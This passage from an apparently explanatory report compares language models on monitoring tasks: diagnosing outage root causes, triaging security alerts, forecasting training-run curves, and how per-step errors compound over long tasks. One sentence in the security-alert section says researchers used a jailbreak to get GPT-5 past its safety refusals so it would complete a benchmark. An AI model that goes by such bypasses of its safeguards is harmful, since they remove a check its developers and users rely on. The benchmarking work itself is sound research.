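To measure consistency, Bi and colleagues ran Luna and Sol three times each. With the SQL agent and Codex, Sol's aptitude (the share of cases solved at least once) was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's, but its unreliability (the share solved in some runs but not all) was 7–8%, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Luna solved about half of the cases in all three runs, and Sol solved about four-fifths. Luna can therefore find nearly every root cause that Sol can find, but an operator can't count on it to do so in any given run.

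As with pass^k, higher accuracy alone explains part of that fall. Purely random errors give a baseline for comparison. If a model had the same chance *p* of solving every case, independently on each run, the share of cases with mixed results over three runs would be

U = 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³

For Luna, with *p* at about 0.69, that comes to 64%, roughly twice the real figure. For Sol, it comes to between 34% and 40%, about five times the real figure. Sol makes fewer errors than Luna, and its errors are much less random. It mostly fails the same cases each time, so an operator can plan for them. This is the best support so far for the weak form of the frontier claim, though it rests on two models from one company.

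The evidence for DeepSeek is also incomplete, because it ran only once per harness. Its 85.6% could come from errors as repeatable as Sol's or as scattered as Luna's. Luna's three runs with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a single trial of a model that varies this much could badly mislead a buyer.

Letting Luna investigate in several steps, by contrast, raised the share of cases it solved at least once by 10 to 11 percentage points with the SQL agent and Codex, compared with the one-shot harness, while its unreliability stayed similar. The models in Laban and Hayashi's test became less consistent when a user revealed the task piece by piece, but Luna had the whole task from the start and chose its own steps.

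More reasoning effort improved accuracy only slightly. Raising Luna from medium to maximum effort, or Sol from medium to extra-high, added 2 to 4 points with the SQL agent and Codex and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Replacing Luna with Sol at medium effort added 14 to 18 points. At higher effort, the models ran more queries and looked at more components, but mostly didn't change their answers. Sol ran fewer queries than Luna (about 25 per case instead of 31 with the SQL agent) and examined fewer components. It looked up the faulty component only slightly more often than Luna did, so most of its advantage probably came from recognising the faulty component once it saw the data.

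These are the cost and time per case for the first run of each combination:

| Model and harness | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 68.9% | $0.009 | 69 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 85.6% | $0.055 | 574 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, SQL agent | 85.6% | $0.083 | 45 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 86.7% | $0.149 | 105 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex, extra-high effort | 88.9% | $0.26 | 277 s |
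| GPT-6 Astra, Codex, extra-high effort | 86.7% | $1.32 | 216 s |

DeepSeek costs about a twenty-fourth as much as Astra for almost the same accuracy, but it takes nearly ten minutes, which is a long time when a shop can't sell anything. Sol with the SQL agent is just as accurate and takes 45 seconds. DeepSeek's delay would hardly matter for a nightly review of minor incidents.

### Naming every cause and nothing else

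Models do much worse when they have to find every cause and add nothing extra. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and IBM launched such a test in May 2026. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 Kubernetes incidents, 19 of them unpublished. Each model works through a saved copy of the incident data with a command line, in the same harness, for up to 100 turns, and tries every incident three times. The score for one attempt is:

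- 0, if the model misses any root cause
- otherwise, correct causes named / all causes named

In one incident, a network policy, which is a rule about which programs may communicate, blocks the shop's front end. A model that names only the policy scores 1. If it also names a service that only showed symptoms, it scores 0.5. If an incident has two causes and the model finds one, it scores 0, even though an engineer might find that partial answer useful.

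At launch, no model reached 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Gemma 4 31B, which is about as large as a small model gets, scored ten points below Opus at 37%, but cost $0.14 per incident compared with $5.38 for Opus. It also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 30% at $2.23 per incident. Gemini's investigations were among the longest, averaging 83 turns compared with 31 for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms, or the tool testers had used to inject the fault, to their list of causes.

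Scores have since risen, but not by much. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer and generally stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, was not in the top three. Its investigations were the shortest of any model's, at 12.9 turns. Missing an incident's second cause loses a lot of points under this scoring, so stopping early may partly explain its lower rank.

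The ranking weakens the case for using only the strongest models. It also gives little support for using a cheap model instead, because even the highest scores are too low for unattended work.

### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also name the right cause without having checked it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. They caused 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique with 11 services and TrainTicket with 41, and saved what each diagnostic tool would have returned so that every model could investigate the same incidents. A diagnosis counts as correct only if both the component and the type of fault are right.

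For each case, annotators also listed the facts that a sound diagnosis needs. One case has the same kind of fault as the inventory case: a service's address looks for labels that its pods don't carry. The investigation is complete if the model has established

M₁ and [M₄ or (M₂ and M₃)]

where M₁ is that the address leads to no pods, M₂ is the labels it looks for, M₃ is the labels the pods actually have, and M₄ is a configuration file showing both sets of labels. The model can collect these facts with whichever tools it likes.

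The table gives the percentage of cases with a correct diagnosis and the percentage with complete evidence, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | OnlineBoutique: correct | OnlineBoutique: complete evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 68 | 40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78 | 65 | 53 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 57 | 63 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72 | 64 | 56 | 42 |
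| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 55 | 25 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 19 | 26 | 26 |

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. These cases make up nearly half of its correct diagnoses. Qwen3-14B more often collected all the evidence and then drew the wrong conclusion.

In one TrainTicket case, a model found that the login service could not reach its database on port 34001, tested the address, and correctly reported that the port number was wrong. It never looked up the port the database was using, 3306, and its evidence was also consistent with the database being down. In another case, a service's response time had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The model correctly attributed this to a deliberate delay in the code, but it had not opened the code.

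To check whether the annotators had demanded too much, Wang and colleagues read 100 correct but incomplete investigations from three models. In 73% the model had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. In 22% it had guessed while other explanations were still open, and in just 5% it had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed. The models also chose from a list of possible components and fault types, which makes a guess more likely to be correct than it would be in a real outage.

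An engineer who receives the diagnosis "wrong port" still has to find the right one. The larger worry is a future incident in which a familiar error message has an unfamiliar cause. A model that relies on the message alone will give its usual answer, and its past accuracy will make that answer look trustworthy. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) similarly argues that tests that score only the component can't distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck". *DataTrace* (2026) also reports lucky guesses in the diagnosis of faulty data pipelines.

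A better model does not necessarily cure the problem. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, gave 500 incidents to two models in the same harness. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, and cost per incident from $0.21 to $4.64. The gain was largest where the fault had travelled furthest. From the shortest chains of services to the longest, Qwen fell from 85.5% to 57.1%, while Sonnet went only from 88.2% to 85.7%. But each model also had to map how the fault had spread, and Lu and colleagues scored the links it drew between services:

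F1 = 2 × correct links drawn / (links drawn + true links)

Qwen scored 0.66 and Sonnet 0.67 when each was scored only on the incidents it diagnosed correctly. The stronger model identified the source of more failures, but its explanations of what went wrong were no more complete.

Changing the harness improved evidence more than accuracy. When Wang and colleagues moved GLM-5.1 from a basic loop of tool calls to the Codex harness, the share of TrainTicket cases with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%, and accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Each case also used about 60% more text.

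More thorough checking would not have been enough to diagnose some faults. TrainTicket's hardest cases involve problems such as slow networks, where every program looks healthy and many services slow down together. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy TrainTicket cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the hard cases, solving 29%. GPT-5's average of 68% therefore hid a class of faults that it never caught. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores don't show how today's frontier models would do.

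### Why scores differ between benchmarks

On some tests, diagnosis looks like a solved problem. Edge Delta, a company that sells AI agents for this work, stages 36 incidents in which a model must find the code change that broke a system, or answer "none" if no change was to blame. In Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, as of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed every one of its 108 attempts. Its scores on the other benchmarks are much lower:

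| Benchmark | What the model must name | What counts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA Bench | The faulty code change, or "none" | Exact match | 100% |
| RCAtlas | Up to five suspects, in order | First suspect is a root cause | 86.7% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Component and type of fault | Both right | Not tested |
| ITBench-AA | Every root cause | None missing, points lost for extras | No higher than 52.5% |

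The same model reaches at least 90% accuracy on one test, narrowly misses that threshold on another, and falls far below it on a third.

Scoring explains part of this. RCAtlas includes five incidents from the same IBM collection as ITBench-AA. On those five, the cheaper models averaged 84% with the SQL agent and 80% with Codex, far above the best score on ITBench-AA. RCAtlas's main score only requires the first suspect to be correct, so wrong names further down the list don't lower it. RCAtlas also takes 14 cases from OpenRCA, an older collection. OpenRCA labels the reason for a fault and the time it began, as *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) explains, but in RCAtlas a model only has to name the component.

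Bi and colleagues removed cases whose data held no sign of the fault. No model could solve those except by luck, so models can't reliably reach 100% accuracy on a benchmark that keeps them. Real incidents are not screened this way, so an operator should expect lower accuracy than RCAtlas suggests.

The harness also affects accuracy. With Luna as the model, accuracy on RCAtlas ranged from 24% in one published agent that answered every case to 69% in Codex. This 45-point gap is wider than the 18-point gap between Luna and Sol when both used Codex. Comparing one company's model in its own harness with another's in a different harness could easily rank the weaker model first.

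Comparisons within a benchmark, with the harness held fixed, are much safer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trails GPT-6 Astra by one point on RCAtlas and by four on RCA Bench, which is reasonably consistent given how much each model's score differs between the two benchmarks. Small models vary enormously on RCA Bench, where Qwen3.8-27B passed 94% of its attempts and gpt-oss-20b passed 22%. On the eight incidents that no code change had caused, Qwen correctly answered "none" 96% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 29% of the time, and in most of its other attempts it wrongly blamed a code change. An engineer who trusted that answer would undo working code while the real fault continued.

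## Accuracy in sorting security alerts and spotting failing training runs

A monitoring model often has to decide whether anything is wrong before there is a known failure to diagnose. Researchers have tested models on two such tasks: deciding whether a security alert comes from a real attack, and deciding from the log of an AI model's training run whether the run is about to fail. The choice of model makes a large difference for security alerts but much less for training runs, where even the best models get little warning from the log.

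### Alerts that come with the evidence

Companies run detection software that checks network traffic and system records against rules and raises an alert when something matches. Most alerts are harmless, because ordinary activity often matches a rule too. Junior analysts usually decide which alerts to close and which to pass to a senior colleague. Passing on a harmless alert wastes the colleague's time, but closing a real one lets the attack continue, because often nobody looks at a closed alert again.

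In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested four models on telling real alerts from false ones, as part of a security benchmark called SIABench. They ran two free intrusion detectors over recorded traffic from two public collections and kept 135 of the resulting alerts. According to the collections' labels, 55 were real and 80 were false. For each alert, a model received the alert's text and a segment of about 10,000 packets of traffic, which it could examine with command-line tools.

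The table gives the number of alerts each model judged correctly.

| Model | Set of 100: real | Set of 100: false | Accuracy | Set of 35: real | Set of 35: false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48/50 (96%) | 50/50 (100%) | 98% | 4/5 (80%) | 30/30 (100%) | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50/50 (100%) | 46/50 (92%) | 96% | 4/5 (80%) | 27/30 (90%) | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47/50 (94%) | 42/50 (84%) | 89% | 4/5 (80%) | 26/30 (87%) | 85.7% |
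| GPT-4o-mini | 43/50 (86%) | 32/50 (64%) | 75% | 4/5 (80%) | 14/30 (47%) | 51.4% |

The models differ most on the false alerts. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, flagged 34 of the 80 as real, and GPT-5 flagged none. GPT-5 also has the best accuracy, but it missed three of the 55 real alerts, while Sonnet missed only one. An operator who worries more about attacks than about analysts' time might reasonably choose Sonnet despite its seven false alarms.

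These test sets are small. In the set of 35, a program that closed every alert without reading it would score 85.7%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-5 made no mistakes on 80 false alerts, but its actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would mean many false alarms at a company with thousands of alerts a day. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. Jajodia and colleagues also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety refusals, to get GPT-5 through all of the benchmark's scenarios. A company unwilling to use one would have to count refusals as failures.

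Sorting alerts was the easier half of the benchmark. The other half has 229 questions about 25 real attacks. They ask, for example, which file the attacker ran and where the stolen data went. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of 11 models, averaging 82% correct per attack, but it answered every question correctly for only eight attacks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 7%. On most questions it repeated the same commands until it ran out of turns.

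### Alerts the model has to investigate

In SIABench, the researchers had already found the relevant traffic, but an analyst normally starts with only the alert and has to decide what to look up. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH to test whether models can do this. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network through Wazuh, a program that stores security records and raises alerts. A model gets one alert and a set of search tools, and must either close or escalate the alert. The test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of which come from an attack.

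Researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to compare five common ways of organising alert investigations. The simplest method, which allows up to three searches before a decision, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Each of the other four added one step, which was either more searches, a majority vote over three investigations, having the model review its own decision, or a list of checking questions. All four missed more attacks than the simplest method, and the one with checking questions missed 70.2% while using more than six times as much text.

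The investigation records show that the model tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only have searched for the wrong thing. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches had found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one had. This mistake is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks, so closing the alert was right about four times out of five.

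Self-review also introduced more errors than it fixed. When the model criticised its own decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones. With checking questions, it corrected 25 and got 132 wrong that had been right. Most of the reversals after self-criticism came without any new evidence, so the model was reinterpreting what it had already read.

The model was also no more thorough before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody reviews the decision to close. In four of the five approaches, it found fewer records before closing an alert.

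Tsegai and colleagues designed a harness called AIDA to prevent these failures. The model plays three roles: an investigator who commits to a decision, a challenger who sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and a judge who requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With GPT-4.1 in all three roles, the miss rate fell to 3.1% and the false alarm rate was about 1%. Each alert cost 11 cents to process, about the same as with the approach that missed 70%.

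The three roles may matter less than the instructions. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full harness, and used less than a fifth as much text. It raised five false alarms, while the full harness raised one. Its instructions state that an empty search doesn't prove an alert harmless, and that for network scans the alert's own text is often the only clue.

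That last hint suits this benchmark very well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that fire when a web server receives malformed requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. With hindsight, escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have beaten every model in the study, with five misses and no false alarms. This isn't a usable policy, since the same errors might be routine on another network, but a model could score very well here by recognising one kind of attack. AIDA also did well on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms, which is better evidence, though from a small sample.

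The next table compares models inside AIDA on the 300 alerts. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall (the share of attacks caught).

| Model | Attacks missed, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

Qwen3.5-9B, which fits easily on one graphics processor, sorted security alerts as well as the much more expensive GPT-4.1 and far better than models eight and thirteen times its size. Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large as Qwen, was useless. Gemma caught every attack but also escalated about one in eight of the harmless alerts. These results don't show that Qwen equals the leading models of 2026, because Tsegai and colleagues tested none of them, and each model judged each alert only once.

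An earlier study also found that small models did better than expected, though its evidence is weaker. In *Comparing Language Models of Different Scales for Security-Focused Tabular Query Generation*, Poladi and Dandapat (2025) had 13 models write and answer questions about sign-ins, devices and user activity, using Microsoft security logs expanded with artificial rows. Two people graded the results. Mistral 7B answered 58% of questions correctly, close to the 62% of two much more capable models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. Phi-4 Reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, reasoned correctly on 78% of questions, ahead of GPT-4o's 70%, but reached the right answer on only 44%.

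The small models matched some larger ones but not the best, GPT-4.1, which answered 82% correctly. GPT-4.1's score rose to 91% when the researchers left out the column descriptions, and when scores change that much, a four-point gap means little. Poladi and Dandapat also cite "o3-mini" as a strong small model, with 88% on reasoning, but in their results that score is for o3, which isn't small.

### Forecasting a training run

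Training an AI model means running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, sometimes for weeks. The program logs its progress as a curve. The model learns from large amounts of text in pretraining and from a smaller, more specialised set in fine-tuning. In both, the curve usually shows the *loss*, a measure of prediction error that should fall. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores for its attempts, the curve shows the *reward*, which should rise. Engineers watch these curves and stop runs that look unlikely to succeed.

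Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can make that judgment. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real runs. A model sees the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code, and predicts the rest at eight points. The score compares the forecast with the laziest alternative, which is to assume that the curve stays at its last value:

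- ratio for one run = average error of the forecast / average error of repeating the last value
- skill = 1 − geometric mean of the ratios

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one that does only as well as repeating the last value has a skill of 0. If the ratios on two runs are 0.25 and 1.5, their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61, and the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39.

A separate task tests whether a model can link settings to their effects. The model receives two complete curves and two sets of settings, and must match each curve to the settings that produced it. Guessing gets half of these right. The table compares all 11 language models with LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program that has no information about the experiment.

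| Forecaster | Skill on loss curves | Skill on reward curves | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.26 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | −0.15 | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.60 | 0.24 | 82% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.55 | −0.04 | 50% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.45 | 0.10 | – |
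| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.42 | −0.16 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.47 | −0.11 | 52% |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | – |

On loss curves, a good curve fitter does about as well as the best language models, because the curves are smooth and the first fifth is enough to predict most of the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores as well on them as Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it does no better than chance at matching training settings to curves. Reward curves are noisier, and the stronger models do better than the rest on them, with the surprising exception of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It correctly identifies what the settings do but repeatedly predicts improvement that doesn't happen.

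On the matching task with two options, five of the nine models tested scored between 82% and 86%, and three scored at chance. The five include the open-weight Kimi K3 and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, so high scores aren't limited to the most expensive models. The high scores didn't hold when Zhao and colleagues offered four options instead of two. No model got more than 34% right, when guessing would get 25%.

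A small model can learn to forecast loss curves. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 8,727 public training runs, which raised its skill to 0.73 on pretraining and 0.71 on fine-tuning, level with the best language model. A 2-billion-parameter version, trained on 918 runs in about an hour on one GPU, matched Claude Opus 5. Some of the runs used for training were linked to test runs, which could have inflated these scores, but the 2-billion-parameter version also did well on 129 runs created later. It scored 0.72 on those, compared with 0.74 for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 for a simple statistical model with no language ability.

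None of the small models given the same training forecast the test's reward curves better than repeating the last value would, and adding more public runs made the 9-billion-parameter model worse. A small trained model could therefore replace an expensive one for one kind of curve but give an operator misleading forecasts for another.

### Warning of a failure in advance

Some runs fail outright, meaning that the loss jumps and never recovers or the reward collapses. Zhao and colleagues took 100 such runs and matched each with two healthy ones. They showed each monitor a short stretch of the log that ended before the failure by 2%, 5% or 10% of the run's planned length. For a run planned to last 50 days, that gives one, two and a half or five days of warning. A monitor's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen healthy one, so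 guessing scores 0.50.

| Monitor | 2% ahead | 5% ahead | 10% ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Boosted trees, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, do as well here as the best language models using only summary numbers from the curve. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper of the two OpenAI models, does as well as Sol.

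In practice, a monitor has to raise an alarm that someone then acts on, so a second test let each monitor check a run up to four times and raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold to allow a false alarm on one healthy run in five. The last two columns of the table show the average amount of training that stopping at the alarm would have saved per failed run and lost per healthy run, as a share of a full run.

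| Monitor | Failures caught | Median warning | Saved per failed run | Cut off per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 41% | 60% of the run | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Gradient rule | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Loss-spike rule | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |

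No monitor in the comparison caught half of the failures. The researchers excluded another simple rule, which caught 51%, because it used the same signal they had used to label 38 of the 100 failures.

The last two columns are discouraging for anyone who wants to stop runs automatically. If *f* is the share of runs that fail, an automatic stop breaks even when

f × saved per failed run = (1 − f) × cut off per healthy run

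If every alarm automatically stopped a run, the boosted trees would cut off more good training than bad when fewer than 46% of all runs fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the threshold is 68%. A person who checked each alarm before stopping the run could avoid much of that loss, but would still miss most of the failures.

### Limits of the model and limits of the data

A model can fail at a task because it misreads the evidence or because the evidence isn't there. A stronger model or a better harness helps only in the first case. One way to tell the two apart is to give the same cases to several readers, because if some succeed, the evidence was there.

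By that test, most of the misses in ALERT-BENCH were due to the reader. The five approaches together caught 199 of the 225 attacks, although the best one alone caught only 134. AIDA, using the same model and the same records, caught 23 of the 26 that all five had missed. Tsegai and colleagues searched for attack alerts whose log line was identical to a harmless one apart from the time and a process number, and found three. AIDA missed all three, and no reader could have identified them from the alert's text alone, but they make up just over 1% of the attacks. Performance on the matching task also depends on the model, since five models could do it and three could not.

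The clearest evidence that the data limits accuracy comes from 232 runs that Zhao and colleagues collected from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 on these runs, and LC-PFN's to 0.09. The logs are sparse, with a median of 7 recorded points in each fiftieth of a run, compared with 59 in the main test sets. When the researchers thinned the main test logs to the same density and added similar noise, even the best smooth curve fitted with hindsight got worse. These changes reproduced 95% of the difference between the two kinds of log.

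Failing runs probably belong in this group too. The best language models and the boosted trees work very differently but score almost the same, and adding GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate to the statistical method brought no clear improvement. We would expect this if both had already found what little warning the curves contain, but it isn't proof, because a better method might still find something that all of these missed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the warning may lie in material the monitors didn't see, such as the model's outputs or the copies of it saved during training, but they haven't tested this.

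Extra effort from the model helps little when the data limit its accuracy. Letting Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol work through the files with tools cost 2 to 18 times as much and changed their skill by at most 0.11. However, showing Sol the complete curves of three similar past runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%.

A one-sentence description can also help a model predict how a training run will end. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the part of the loss curve shown to Sol and Opus couldn't reveal it. When told about the change, both correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss at the end of the visible curve was right 46% of the time.

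## How small errors per step add up over a task

Diagnosing a failure or investigating an alert takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. GPT-6 Luna needed 31 queries to trace the online shop's refused connection. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p* whatever happens at the others, and one wrong step ruins the whole. The chance of completing the task correctly is

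P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To find the longest task that the model completes with a success rate of at least *s*, set pⁿ ≥ s and take logarithms, which gives n ln p ≥ ln s. Because ln p is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≤ ln s / ln p

| Right at each step | Success over 20 steps | Longest task at 50% success | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps | 2 | none |
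| 99% | 82% | 68 steps | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps | 105 | 10 |

An operator who wants whole tasks done correctly 99% of the time can give only one-step tasks to a model that is 99% accurate per step, but can give ten-step tasks to one that is 99.9% accurate. When the accuracy per step, *p*, is close to 1, ln *p* is roughly −(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can handle at the same overall success rate.

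This would explain why a modest difference in ability could become a large difference in reliability, which is the weak form of the frontier claim. It fits the gap between Gemma and Opus on company data, which widened once both worked in many steps. In Bi and colleagues' tests, Luna scored 68.5% over about 31 SQL queries and Sol scored 84.1% over about 25. If every query had to succeed, those scores would imply 98.8% and 99.3% accuracy per query, a difference that a test of single queries would hardly reveal. But nobody measured accuracy per query, and a useless query often does no harm because the model can try another.

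The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects its errors, and either assumption may be wrong.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

A long task usually tests planning, knowledge and execution together. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the list), so any mistake is in execution.

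The researchers tested two open-weight families, Qwen3 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 68 turns before that happened. Within each family the larger models lasted longer, although most of the smaller ones did just as well on a single step.

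Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the build-up of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so earlier errors didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

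When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and increasing model size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

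Thinking before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing the text, or because the harness deleted their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

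Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single answer. In a second test, models added lists of numbers, and the researchers looked for the longest list each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four numbers, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula above, those last three results correspond to about one error in 10,000, 2,000 and 500 additions respectively, differences too small to detect with a short test. These are 2025 models on an artificial task that any monitoring system would do with a calculator, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to real work.

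### Clustered errors and repaired errors

Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption, but it doesn't make pⁿ an overestimate of success. It starts only after a first mistake, so it adds errors to runs that have already failed and doesn't reduce the number of error-free runs. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors. If 5% of steps go wrong at random, 36% of 20-step runs are error-free, compared with 95% if the same number of errors are concentrated in as few runs as possible. Raising average per-step accuracy to the power *n* therefore underestimates the success rate of a model whose errors cluster. A decline in accuracy as the task gets longer, even in runs with no mistakes so far, does push success below pⁿ.

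Repairs push success the other way. If a model repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do damage, the formula becomes

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding at a 20-step task. Repairing a fifth of the errors raises that chance to 44%, and repairing half raises it to 60%.

Some agents can repair about half of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs, and the agents had repaired 725 of the errors without help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's page. Duan and colleagues conclude that such repairs can help agents complete their tasks. Part of the link between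 repairs and completion is probably due to task difficulty, since errors in an easy task are likely to be easier to fix.

A small model, Qwen3-8B, did much worse on the long tool-use tasks in *ReflectPO* (2026), where it later repaired only 18.7% of its wrong steps. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a stronger model could be more reliable because it repairs more of its errors, even if it makes them just as often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, likewise found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, instead of repeating failed actions.

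Failures often happen even though the agents have the information they need to recover. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, information that contradicted the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages don't show how often agents repair errors in general, because the sample excluded successful runs.

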